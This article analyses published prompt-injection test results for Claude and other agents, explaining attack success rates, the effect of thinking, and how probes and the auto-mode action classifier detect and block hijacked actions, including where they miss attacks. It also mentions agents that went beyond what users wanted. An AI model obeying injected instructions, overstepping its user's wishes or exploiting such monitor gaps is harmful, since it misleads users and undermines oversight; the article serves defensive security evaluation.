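For Opus 4.8, the equal-chances figure overstates the number of broken scenarios by 45, because successful attacks were concentrated in some environments. They were even more concentrated for Opus 5, where only about a quarter of the expected number of scenarios were broken. The few successful attacks against Sonnet 5 were spread almost as widely as possible.

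This explains why the two rates give such different comparisons of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5's per-attempt rate is four times as high, 3.70% against 0.93%, but attackers broke 11 of its scenarios and nine of Sonnet 5's. An attacker who gets one try at a random scenario is more likely to succeed against Opus 5, but one who gets ten tries at each will break about as many with either model. In the few scenarios where attacks succeed, they work about four times in ten tries against Opus 5 and usually only once in ten against Sonnet 5.

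Even the fourfold gap may be partly chance. The clustered standard error depends on the number of successes in each scenario, which Anthropic doesn't publish, but the totals give a range for it. The error is smallest if the successes were spread evenly over the broken scenarios and largest if they were concentrated in as few as possible. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the 2.8-percentage-point difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is between about 1.1 and 1.6 points. The difference is therefore between 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between 11 and 9 broken scenarios could easily be due to chance.

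In the browser, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 with Opus 4.8 to 11 with Opus 5, a drop far too large to be noise. In coding it fell from 23 to 13 of 40, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors under the same assumption. In computer use it fell from seven to one of 14, a large drop that only just exceeds what chance could produce.

A test with 14 scenarios can detect only very large differences in the per-scenario rate. When two models run on the same scenarios, only those that break for one model but not the other help show which is more vulnerable. If the models were equally vulnerable, each such scenario would be equally likely to favour either one. Five scenarios would all favour the same model about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. The result can therefore pass the usual 5% threshold only if at least six of the 14 scenarios favour the same model.

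The ranking of models also depends on the surface. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar rates in coding and computer use, but in the browser, attackers succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5, and broke 71 scenarios compared with 11. The difference may be due to how the models read web pages, or to the attacks, which came from people in the browser test and from Shade in the others. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

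Newer models don't always have lower attack success rates. In the May browser results, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, had a per-attempt rate of 5.9% and a per-scenario rate of 14.0%. Two months later, its successor, Mythos 5, had rates of 29.7% and 55.0%. The attacks came from work on Opus 4.7 in both cases, so their age can't explain the rise. VentureBeat had read the May figures as falling with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

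### Newer models and a stronger attacker

The September card adds Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted customers as Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anthropic ran the injection tests on Fable 5.1 and retested three older models, including Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5.

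In the runs below, probes and auto mode were off, but the classifiers that block dangerous cyber and biology requests stayed on. When one of those classifiers blocks a request, an older model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. For cyber requests the older model is Opus 4.8, so some results listed for newer models are results for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
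|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31/40 | not available |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31/40 | not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27/40 | 3.61%, 29/40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7/40 | 0.15%, 4/40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38/40 | not available |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5 | 86.87%, 40/40 | not reported |
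| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40/40 | 84.94%, 40/40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36/40 | 40.30%, 40/40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%, 2/14 | not available |
| Computer use | Fable 5 | 2.50%, 6/14 | not reported |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18%, 1/14 | 3.57%, 4/14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4/14 | 4.86%, 7/14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10/110 | not available |
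| Browser | Fable 5 | 6.04%, 18/110 | not available |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7/110 | not available |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.28%, 2/110 | not available |

In the coding tests with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered as the fallback for 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself and in 9.77% of those that Opus 4.8 answered for it. Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 9.26% therefore almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

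The same mechanism probably explains most of the apparent decline of Opus 5. Between July and September, its per-attempt coding rate with thinking rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from 13 to 27, against what Anthropic describes as the same attacker. The per-scenario rate is especially sensitive to fallbacks, because a few requests reaching a weaker model in each scenario are enough to break many scenarios at least once.

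The zero success rate for Fable 5.1's own answers is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the 369 requests it answered are not a random sample of the attacks. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have sent the most dangerous-looking ones to Opus 4.8. The same selection applied with the stronger attacker, where Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, again with no successful attacks.

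Anthropic's figures for the browser test allow a rough breakdown by whether another model took over from Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts, or about 121, and 20 of those attempts succeeded (about 17%). Opus 5 took over in another 5%, and one of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered throughout in the remaining attempts, about 920, of which eight succeeded (just under 1%).

The September browser figures aren't directly comparable with the July ones. In September, Anthropic used 110 environments instead of 129 and ran every model at high effort. Fable 5's per-attempt rate was 6.04%, about a fifth of Mythos 5's 29.7% in July, although the two are versions of the same model. If fallbacks to Opus 4.8 had any effect, they should have raised the September rate. The change in environments or the effort setting may account for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

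In computer use, Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 by the per-attempt rate but better by the per-scenario rate. Two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Neither difference means much. Anthropic considers the per-attempt gap indistinguishable from noise, and the per-scenario gap disappears once we exclude one of the Fable 5.1 successes, which was actually against Opus 4.8.

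The stronger coding attacker gives the clearest evidence about how far low rates can be trusted. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, again on the 40 test scenarios. Opus 5's per-attempt rate with thinking was 0.56% in July and 90.93% against this attacker. Fallbacks can't account for most of that. Suppose 57% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, as they did with the earlier attacker, and every one of those attacks succeeded. About 79% of the attempts that Opus 5 answered itself would still have to succeed to produce the overall rate. (Anthropic doesn't give the actual fallback share for Opus 5 in this test, but it confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 directly.)

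A better attacker has overturned a near-zero coding rate before. In February, VentureBeat reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In May, the retrained attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. Near-zero coding rates have so far applied only to the particular model and attacker tested. Anthropic regards the newest version as a stress test much more permissive than real conditions, but plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

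The stronger attacker broke at least 36 of the 40 scenarios against every model, so the per-scenario rate no longer separates the models well. The per-attempt rate still does, ranging from 19.47% for Sonnet 5 to 90.93% for Opus 5. With the earlier attacker, those two models had looked almost equally safe, with per-attempt rates of 0.31% and 0.56%.

### Does thinking make an agent harder to hijack?

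Opus 4.8 provides the best evidence, because the labelling error didn't affect it and Anthropic tested it without fallbacks. The effect of thinking differed by surface. In coding, thinking lowered the per-attempt rate from 17.44% to 7.03% and the number of broken scenarios from 38 to 23. In the browser, it raised the per-attempt rate from 17.8% to 31.5% and the number of broken scenarios from 60 to 81. In computer use, the per-attempt rate was slightly higher with thinking on (7.14% against 6.21%), but fewer scenarios were broken (seven against nine).

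The coding result is very unlikely to be chance. Both settings ran on the same 40 scenarios, and attacks succeeded in 23 with thinking on and 38 with thinking off, so they must have succeeded under both settings in at least 21 (23 + 38 − 40). At that minimum overlap, attacks succeeded only with thinking off in 17 scenarios and only with thinking on in two. If thinking made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 0.1% of the time. A larger overlap would make the split more lopsided and even less likely.

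The per-attempt rates in coding differ by 10.4 points, but this result is less decisive because its standard error could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.1 points, depending on how the successes were distributed across scenarios. If a few scenarios produced most of the successes, the difference could reflect what happened in two or three of them.

In the browser, the per-attempt rate gives slightly stronger evidence of a difference between the two settings than the scenario counts do. The per-attempt difference is 13.7 points, with a standard error between 2.7 and 4.8 points, so it is at least 2.8 standard errors. The scenario counts differ in the same direction, by 21 environments. If results under the two settings were unrelated, a difference that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The probability would rise to about 6% if the environments broken under each setting had as few in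 common as the totals allow, but this seems implausible because environments that were weak under one setting would have to be unusually strong under the other.

The computer-use result is inconclusive. The per-attempt difference is 26 successes out of 2,800 attempts, and a single scenario can account for up to 200 successes. The difference in broken scenarios is two, and even in the most favourable case, chance would produce a gap like that half the time.

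The same tests on three earlier models help to show which of these effects are general. The figures come from Anthropic's May card.

| Surface | Model | Per-attempt, on | Per-attempt, off | Per-scenario, on | Per-scenario, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 10.43% | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 45.26% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
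| Computer use | Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 0.39% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 42.9% | 64.3% |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| Browser | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 41.1% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 47.3% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 3.7% | 14.0% | 10.8% |

In coding, attacks succeeded less often against every model when thinking was on. The per-attempt rate without thinking was 2.5 times the rate with thinking for Opus 4.8, 4.5 times for Opus 4.7 and 3.6 times for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had too few successful attacks for a useful ratio. Thinking seems to have protected this generation of models against this attacker, but the results aren't independent confirmations, since the models share a developer and were tested with the same attacker and scenarios.

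There is good evidence that thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser, but little evidence that it does so for browser agents in general. Thinking made almost no difference to Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. For both models, the per-attempt and per-scenario rates moved in opposite directions, by amounts well within chance. Mythos Preview became slightly more vulnerable with thinking on, but the difference was only about four scenarios.

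Thinking also had mixed effects on a fixed set of tool-use attacks. Anthropic reports that, with up to 100 attempts, thinking lowered the attack success rate from 14.4% to 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and from 20.7% to 15.9% against Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 4.8% to 6.0% against Opus 4.7.

For the Claude 5 models, only the corrected September figures compare thinking with no thinking. In computer use, both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had lower rates with thinking on. Opus 5's per-attempt rate was 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without, which corresponds to about five successes and 100 successes. But for each model, attackers succeeded in only three more scenarios without thinking than with it. If thinking had no effect, three scenarios with differing results would all favor the same setting a quarter of the time.

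The mislabelled July runs show how much the results move when the setting hardly changes. Sonnet 5 had a computer-use rate of 2.25% with extended thinking and 6.04% with adaptive thinking. The corrected run without thinking fell between these, at 4.86%. In coding, attackers broke 13 of Opus 5's scenarios in one July run and eight in the other, although the model could think in both. Adaptive thinking may have skipped the reasoning at some important steps, so the runs aren't exact repetitions. Even so, a difference of three scenarios in 14 or five in 40 is weak evidence that thinking matters.

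The strength of the attacker also seems to matter. Against the earlier coding attacker, Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with thinking on, with about 24 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts instead of 12, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion. Against the stronger attacker, thinking cut the attacker's per-attempt success rate from 40.30% to 19.47%. That difference is at least two standard errors however the successes were distributed, and Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the earlier coding test that could confuse the comparison. The number of broken scenarios fell only from 40 to 36, so thinking gave little protection against an attacker with 200 tries, but it roughly halved the chance of success for an attacker with one.

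Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5's per-attempt attack success rate instead rose with thinking, from 84.94% to 90.93%. Attackers broke all 40 scenarios under both settings, so only the per-attempt rate distinguishes them. The published totals don't show whether the six-point difference exceeds the noise. A slightly different share of fallbacks in the two runs could also have produced it.

Anthropic does not explain the effects of thinking, so the explanations here are conjecture. Reasoning could lower the attack success rate by helping a model recognize that an instruction came from a file or a web page and not from the user. It could also raise the rate if the model reasons that the injected instruction belongs to its task. Coding agents may benefit more because a stray instruction stands out in a code file, while a web page is normally full of buttons and requests that an agent has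 to act on to finish its work.

Another possibility is that thinking makes an agent better at whatever it has decided to do. The browser test counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, so a hijacked agent that clicks the wrong button counts as a failed attack. A model that reasons carefully might resist attacks just as often but carry out the injected task more reliably when it is hijacked. This would fit the browser results for Opus 4.8, where the repeat rate rose from 38% to 50% with thinking on. But thinking also raised the number of broken scenarios by 21, and better execution would explain that increase only if, with thinking off, many hijacked agents had failed at a late step.

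Opus 4.7's rates were almost the same with thinking on and off, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the red-teamers tuned their attacks to models that think. They worked against Opus 4.7, so such tuning should have made it more vulnerable with thinking on. To test the remaining explanations, Anthropic could separately count how often the agent begins to follow an injection and how often it finishes the harmful task. It could also have Gray Swan train one attacker for each thinking setting.

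## The same tests with safeguards switched on

Anthropic also ran the coding, computer-use and browser tests with its safeguards on. It added probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode (probes plus the action-blocking classifier) for the browser. With auto mode on, browser attacks almost never succeeded. Probes alone usually reduced the number of successful attempts, but in computer use, at least one attack still succeeded in about as many scenarios as before.

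### How probes and auto mode work

When the agent opens a file, fetches a web page or gets output from another tool, a probe scans the result before it enters the model's context, the text that the model works from. Anthropic describes its probes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, the numerical patterns that form as the model processes text.

When the probe described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* detects a likely injection, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The model still reads the injection and could obey it, so the probe lowers the chance of a hijack without ruling it out.

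The classifier in auto mode is a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system) that reviews the agent's proposed actions before they run, except for low-risk steps such as reading a file. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This keeps injected text away from the classifier and prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flags.

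After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal along with an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system hands the decision to a person, or stops the program if nobody is there to ask.

In auto mode, an attacker therefore has to hijack the agent despite the probe and then get the resulting action past the classifier. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. If that is true, their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But acting at different points doesn't guarantee independence. If the classifier tends to miss the same attacks as the probe, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%.

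### Results with probes

The table shows each rate from Anthropic's July card, first without probes and then with them. "Adaptive" marks the runs that Anthropic mislabelled as "without thinking".

| Surface | Model and setting | Per-attempt rate | Broken scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5, adaptive | 0.41% → 0.18% | 8 → 4 of 40 |
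| Coding | Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% → 4.11% | 38 → 26 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5, adaptive | 0.29% → 0.13% | 6 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5, adaptive | 0.39% → 0.43% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
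| Computer use | Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% → 3.75% | 9 → 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5, adaptive | 6.04% → 3.82% | 7 → 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5, thinking | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |

In coding, probes stopped about 70% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking on, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only about a third. The rest of the improvement came from a lower repeat rate, which fell from 12.2% to 5.6%. In a scenario the attacker could break, about 24 of 200 attempts succeeded without probes and about 11 with them. For Opus 5 with thinking on, both rates fell by about two thirds.

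In computer use, probes look useful by the per-attempt rate but not by the per-scenario rate. In Sonnet 5's adaptive run, probes cut successful attempts by 37%, from about 169 to 107, but the number of broken scenarios stayed the same. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, successful attempts fell from about 200 to 143, while broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. An attacker with one try would do worse against either model with probes on, but over 200 tries, probes made no visible difference to how many scenarios the attacker could break.

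### Why stopping most successes can leave scenarios open

Without probes, the attacker broke one computer-use scenario against Opus 5 with thinking on, succeeding in about 15 of 200 attempts, or 7.5%. Suppose a filter stops 90% of such successes at random. The success rate per attempt drops to 0.75%, but the chance that all 200 attempts fail is only 0.9925^200, or 22%, so the attacker still has a 78% chance of breaking the scenario. To get that chance below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.7% of successes.

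With ten attempts, the same filter would look much better, cutting the chance of breaking this scenario from 54% to 7%. This makes it hard to compare how safeguards affected the share of scenarios broken in the browser, where attackers had ten attempts, and in coding and computer use, where they had 200.

By contrast, a filter that detects every injection of a certain kind stops all attacks in scenarios where only that kind works, and extra attempts don't help. The next table compares the two filters in a made-up test with ten scenarios, each with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt.

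| Filter | Per-attempt rate | Expected per-scenario rate at 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | over 99.9% |
| Stops 90% of successes at random | 0.75% | 78% |
| Stops all successes in nine scenarios and none in the tenth | 0.75% | 10% |

Anthropic's May card has real results close to both patterns, in each case with thinking off. In coding, safeguards cut the per-attempt rate for Sonnet 4.6 by 81%, from 45.26% to 8.70%, but attacks still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. In the browser, the per-attempt rate for Mythos Preview fell by only a third, from 3.7% to 2.5%, but the per-scenario rate fell from 10.8% to 3.1%, and the repeat rate rose from about 34% to 81%. The browser safeguards seem to have protected most of the scenarios where attacks worked occasionally and left about four where attacks worked eight times in ten.

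The published totals usually don't show which pattern applies. For Opus 4.8 in coding with thinking on, about 562 attempts succeeded across 23 scenarios before probes. If those successes were spread evenly, a random filter that let 30% of them through would probably leave all 23 scenarios broken. If three scenarios accounted for nearly all the successes and the other 20 had one each, the same filter would leave only about nine broken. In fact, 15 scenarios were still broken with probes on. A random filter could easily produce that result, but so could one that removes whole kinds of attack. Success counts for each scenario, with and without probes, would help distinguish the two.

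### Why broken scenarios can rise

With probes on, the attacker succeeded in 11 of Mythos 5's coding scenarios, up from eight without them, and in eight of Opus 4.8's computer-use scenarios, up from seven. These increases are surprising because a probe only adds a warning, which would not be expected to make an agent easier to hijack.

Chance can explain rises of this size, because the attacks with and without probes are separate runs. If an attack has a 0.35% chance of success on each attempt, 200 attempts will break the scenario about half the time. Even under identical conditions, the scenario would then be unbroken in the first run and broken in the second in a quarter of comparisons. If probes halved the chance per attempt, this would still happen in about 15% of comparisons.

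Anthropic traced the rise for Opus 4.8 to one scenario, where none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one did with them. Opus 5's per-attempt rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% because of one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic considers indistinguishable from noise. The three extra scenarios that broke for Mythos 5 are also weak evidence of a real change. Even if the original eight all broke again, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Mythos 5's successes fell only from about 36 to 33, so probes had no clear benefit for that model in coding.

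The computer-use results as a whole are harder to dismiss. With safeguards on, the number of broken scenarios rose in five of the 13 combinations of model and thinking setting in the May and July cards, stayed the same in seven and fell in one. In the May card, safeguards cut Sonnet 4.6's per-attempt rate with thinking on from 12.0% to 6.21%, but its broken scenarios rose from six to nine of 14. With thinking off, they rose from nine to 11. Opus 4.7's broken scenarios rose from one to two with thinking on and from three to five with it off.

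The increases add up to nine broken scenarios and the decreases to one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, or more often if some changes cancelled out within the totals. In coding, by contrast, the number of broken scenarios fell in ten of the same 13 combinations and rose in only one. Probes most likely do little to stop an attacker with 200 attempts from breaking computer-use scenarios. The evidence that they make additional scenarios breakable is weak, especially since a reader would notice this pattern only after seeing the results.

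### Auto mode in the browser

Auto mode had a much larger effect. With thinking on, the number of browser scenarios in which attackers beat Opus 4.8 fell from 81 of 129 to one, and successful attempts fell from about 406 to one. Broken scenarios fell from 11 to none for Opus 5 and from 71 to none for Mythos 5. The Decoder called the zero for browser agents "a big deal" and noted that it holds only with auto mode on.

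Attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios in ten attempts each. By the formula for tests without successes, they could still break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios with ten attempts at each, at 95% confidence.

Using all 1,290 attempts would give a limit ten times lower, 0.23%, but repeated attempts in one scenario aren't independent tests. Suppose attacks always work in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The per-attempt rate would then be 2%, almost nine times the supposed limit. A test of 129 scenarios would still miss every vulnerable one about 7% of the time, however many attempts it made per scenario, and only adding scenarios would reduce that chance. The zeros for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 don't lower the limit for Opus 5, because those models ran on the same 129 scenarios.

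The 2.3% limit also does not cover attacks developed directly against Opus 5 in auto mode, because the red-teamers developed theirs against Opus 4.7.

### "With safeguards" can mean different systems

In May, Anthropic reported that 0.5% of browser attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with safeguards and thinking on. In July, it reported 0.08% for the same model, again with thinking on. The rates without safeguards were the same in both cards, so a reader could easily conclude that the safeguards became six times as effective in two months.

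But the two figures come from different systems. The May test used the safeguards Anthropic deployed at the time, apparently probes without the action classifier. The July test used auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards, in its Claude Cowork product.

The difference may also be partly luck. Six or seven attempts succeeded in May, across five scenarios, compared with one in July. If the two systems were equally good, a gap of four scenarios would occur at least 12.5% of the time. With thinking off, attacks succeeded in no scenarios in May and in one in July.

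These results are compatible with the two layers failing independently, but they can't confirm it. In a separate test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. If it missed the same share of the six or seven attacks that got through in May, the expected number of successes in July would be about 0.4. The one success in July is close to that, but it would also fit a considerably higher miss rate.

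### An outside test of auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts in each, on models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. By the same formula as before, with no successes in 72 scenarios, the true per-scenario rate for each model could still be up to about 4.1%.

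It is hard to tell from this test how much auto mode contributed, because these models resisted nearly every attack without it. When the agents could act without approval or additional safeguards, the average per-attempt attack success rate for Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. As in Anthropic's own browser test, the attacks came from work on Opus 4.7.

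OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) when Codex had full access to the computer and in 5.83% (42 of 720) with Auto-review, a mode in which Codex reviews actions automatically. That means about 69% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review. Anthropic didn't publish the number of broken scenarios. With at most ten successes per scenario, the 42 successes could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios (7%) or as many as 42 (58%). Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

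Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called Anthropic's claims for auto mode "big" and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Rehberger reported in late August that an attack outside the tested set succeeded in 10 of 15 runs against Opus 5 in auto mode.

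### Who gets which protection

Anthropic runs probes by default in most of its agentic products. In Claude Cowork they are always on, even when the user hasn't chosen auto mode, so no Cowork customer has the set-up that was tested "without safeguards" in the July browser test. In July, auto mode was available in every Anthropic product that can control Chrome through the company's connectors.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026, although people who had chosen another default could keep it. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through the Claude API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic planned to make it the default for these users too within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week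 in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

These announcements concern Anthropic's own products. A company that builds its own agent on the API may not have either layer. Unless it has confirmed that it does, the rates without safeguards are the safer guide.

### Earlier safeguards

Anthropic's first browser safeguards barely reduced attack success. In November 2025, Anthropic compared the original safeguards in its Chrome extension with an improved set. For Opus 4.5, the per-attempt rate was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. Three other models had similar results, with rates of 12.0% to 13.8% with no safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved ones.

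With 100 attempts in each environment, a per-attempt rate of 1.4% is compatible with any per-scenario rate from 1.4% to 100%. Anthropic warned that a rate of 1% still "represents meaningful risk".

In February 2026, Anthropic published per-attempt and per-scenario attack success rates for Opus 4.6 in computer use. With thinking on, safeguards cut the per-attempt rate by almost half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. The share of scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which means safeguards protected only three of the 11 scenarios that had been broken without them. Safeguards worked better in coding for the older Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking off, where the per-attempt rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7% and the 200-attempt rate from 87.5% to 25.0%.

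### What safeguards cost ordinary users

The easiest way to stop more attacks is to flag more content, but people will turn off a safeguard that constantly interrupts harmless work. In February, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with a version that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use and responded faster. The new version did slightly worse in the attack test. Out of 389 scenarios, attacks succeeded in three against Opus 4.6 instead of one, six against Opus 4.5 instead of four, and eight against Sonnet 4.5 instead of six. Each difference could easily be due to chance, though all three were in the same direction. It seems reasonable to accept a small loss of protection for so many fewer false alarms.

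Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 4.8 in May. With safeguards and thinking on, 2.09% of coding attacks succeeded against it, compared with 0.43% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression, but considered Opus 4.8 the better compromise between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. It didn't publish a false-alarm rate for either model with those results, so readers can't check that judgment.

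On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the auto mode classifier's quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated actions, just as the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one block. Most of these blocks only force a retry, since the agent can look for another way. The payroll company Gusto reported that about 10% of its sessions included a block, counting justified ones.

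The longer reasoning that removes false alarms also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. The miss rate on the synthetic attempts to send data out rose from 1.8% after the quick check to 5.7% after the full process. The full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The real cases mostly involved overeager agents rather than hijacked ones, but Anthropic says it tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour.

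Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user to approve risky actions, and users approve 97% of these requests. To test this safeguard, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in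 a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

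## Competitions and fixed attack sets: how success grows with more attempts

The attacks in Anthropic's own tests came from one automated tool or from a small group of professionals. Public competitions bring in hundreds of people who attack many developers' models for prize money, and the organisers can replay the successful attacks against later models. The organisers usually report success within k attempts, where k is 1, 10, 15 or 100.

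### From a competition to a curve

In a typical competition, the organisers put agents from several developers into simulated scenarios and hide the models' names. Participants write attacks, see how the agent responds and try again. Afterwards, the organisers collect the successful attacks, remove duplicates and cap the number from each pairing of model and scenario so the easiest targets don't dominate the set. They then run these attacks unchanged against each model they want to compare.

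Each scenario has its own pool of attacks, because an injection written for a mailbox is of little use in a code repository. If two of the 20 attacks in a pool work against a certain model, an attacker who draws one at random has a 10% chance of success. With ten different attacks, the chance is 76.3%, by the usual estimator for success within k attempts. A tester can calculate this probability for every scenario and average the results, so the published rate at k = 10 need not correspond to a whole number of scenarios.

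The imagined attacker picks attacks at random and learns nothing from failure. Someone who knew which attacks had worked best elsewhere would start with those and succeed more often on the first try. Ten attempts here means ten different texts, each tried once.

An early government test repeated the same text instead. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff attacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks, and ran each attack 25 times for five harmful goals. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% within 25. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within six attempts. About a fifth of the cases must therefore have had a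 far lower chance, possibly zero.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and prizes totaled $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could attack through the chat as well as through material the agent read, so the results cover more than prompt injection.

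About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly in every scenario it was tested on. The 1.8 million attempts averaged about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario. With so many attempts, the per-scenario rate was 100% for every model, so it couldn't be used to tell which was safer.

To compare the models, Zou and colleagues divided the number of successes by the number of user sessions. The average rate was 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect attacks (those hidden in material the agent reads) and 5.7% for direct ones. The average is probably so much higher than 3.4% partly because a session can include several attempts. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which Zou and colleagues warn may have inflated its rate, presumably because participants arrived with attacks they had already refined on other models.

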